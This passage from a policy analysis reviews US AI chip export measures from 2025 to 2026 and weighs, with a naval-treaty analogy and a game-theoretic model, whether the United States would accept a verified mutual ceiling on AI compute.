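| Measure | Whose compute it restricts | Ceiling on the American total |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Middle-tier and embargoed countries, and American companies' sites abroad | None |
| AI export order, July 2025 | Nobody's | None |
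| Summit measures, September 2026 | Nobody's | None |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Companies from embargoed countries, and buyers in five more countries | None |

By the rough estimate above, the Diffusion Rule would have cost chipmakers a few per cent of their sales, and it left American companies free to build without limit at home. Even so, protests from industry and partners, together with a change of president, ended it before anyone had to comply. A common ceiling of 20 units would take away almost three-quarters of the leader's compute, so the companies that fought the Diffusion Rule would presumably fight the ceiling much harder.

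Part of the reason is that private companies buy most American AI chips, so a cap would save the US Treasury little and would reduce tax revenue and economic growth. The US government therefore lacks one of the motives that the naval powers had for signing the 1922 treaty, which saved them the cost of battleships.

However, nobody has made the United States a serious offer. Xi's network would not cap China's own compute, and neither government has proposed a verified ceiling for both. In Aarne and Petrie's game, a leader that expects to win refuses an equal agreement when the danger of catastrophe is low but signs when it is higher. American policy since 2025 fits a government that thinks it is winning and considers the danger fairly low. A frightening incident could quickly raise its estimate of the danger, and a fast-growing Chinese chip industry could make it less confident of winning.

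Lagging states generally prefer a guaranteed balance to a leader's promises, and this record gives them little to rely on. In under two years the US gave middle-tier countries a fixed allowance, withdrew it, encouraged them to buy more American technology, and then required licences from five of them. An exchange of figures on how many chips each country has would be a modest first test of whether the two leading states want a mutual limit, but the White House announced none after the September summit.
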